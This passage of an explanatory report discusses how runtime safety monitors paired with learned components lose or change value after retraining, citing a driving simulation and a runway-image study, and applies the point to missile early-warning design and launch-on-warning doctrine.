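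| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, then 0.51 | 75%, then 60% | 0.173, then 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, then 0.55 | 74%, then 60% | 0.192, then 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version of the network drove better than the second, but the car protected by the monitor crashed more often with the fifth version. With twice the vehicles, the fifth version had 26 per cent fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18 per cent more with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Applying the coverage measured with the second version to the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39 per cent.

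Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers mean little outside the simulation. Their best driver still crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor, and they studied only one course of training. In light traffic, the difference between 0.120 and 0.125 may be chance. The test also favoured the monitor, since its false alarms could not cause accidents. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitor did reduce crashes for all five versions.

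Follow-up studies with a well-trained network are hard to find. The closest later evidence comes from Dario and colleagues, whose runway monitors also varied in value depending on their input data. One monitor, which examined values inside the network, improved safety on ordinary images about as much as the other monitors while rejecting far fewer images. On corrupted images, it added almost nothing because another monitor had already caught most of the errors. This effect is different because the network did not change, but it supports the same caution about measuring a monitor once and reusing the figure.

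The same thing could happen in missile warning under a backstop rule. Suppose an early version of the learned detector catches 75 of the 80 bright launches and 18 of the 20 faint ones, or 93 in total. The simple detector catches the five bright launches it missed, so the system catches 98. After retraining, the learned detector catches all 80 bright launches but only 16 faint ones, or 96 in total. The simple detector now adds none, so the system's total falls to 96. A team that tested only the learned detector would report an improvement even though the system catches two fewer launches.

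This doesn't contradict the simplex proof, because when that proof applies, the monitor catches every error, whichever version of the learned component is running. A monitor for missile warning would catch only some errors, and its value would depend on which errors the learned component made. The promise that developers can retrain the component without repeating the safety work would therefore not hold. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the learned component and monitor together after every change, which is much more work than testing them separately.

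### When the objection holds

The objection holds in full when the monitor is a detector with a veto. It also holds when the learned component relies on patterns that nobody can turn into a simple test. If a network distinguishes a missile from a sunlit cloud by a subtle flicker that engineers can't describe, they must either accept the network's classification without verification or do without it.

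The objection fails where the evidence is in the data but hard to find, as with a dim booster whose heat signal can be added up over many images. For gliders, a monitor can avoid the objection by using looser rules about how they fly, though this causes some additional false alarms. The objection hardly arises for a cruise missile below the radar's horizon or a weapon that looks exactly like a satellite, because the learned component has no useful data that would let it outperform the simple detector.

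In one part of the American system, the limit is deliberate. Wright and Fetter write that current doctrine makes dual phenomenology a condition for launching silo-based missiles on warning. In their timeline, staff notify the president between four and nine minutes after launch, before any radar has confirmed it. Satellites alone can raise the alarm, but this one form of retaliation also requires radar confirmation. A learned component that found attacks sooner in satellite data could give leaders more time to prepare, but it could not make that launch option available earlier. Since submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, protection against a false alarm is probably worth losing some speed here.
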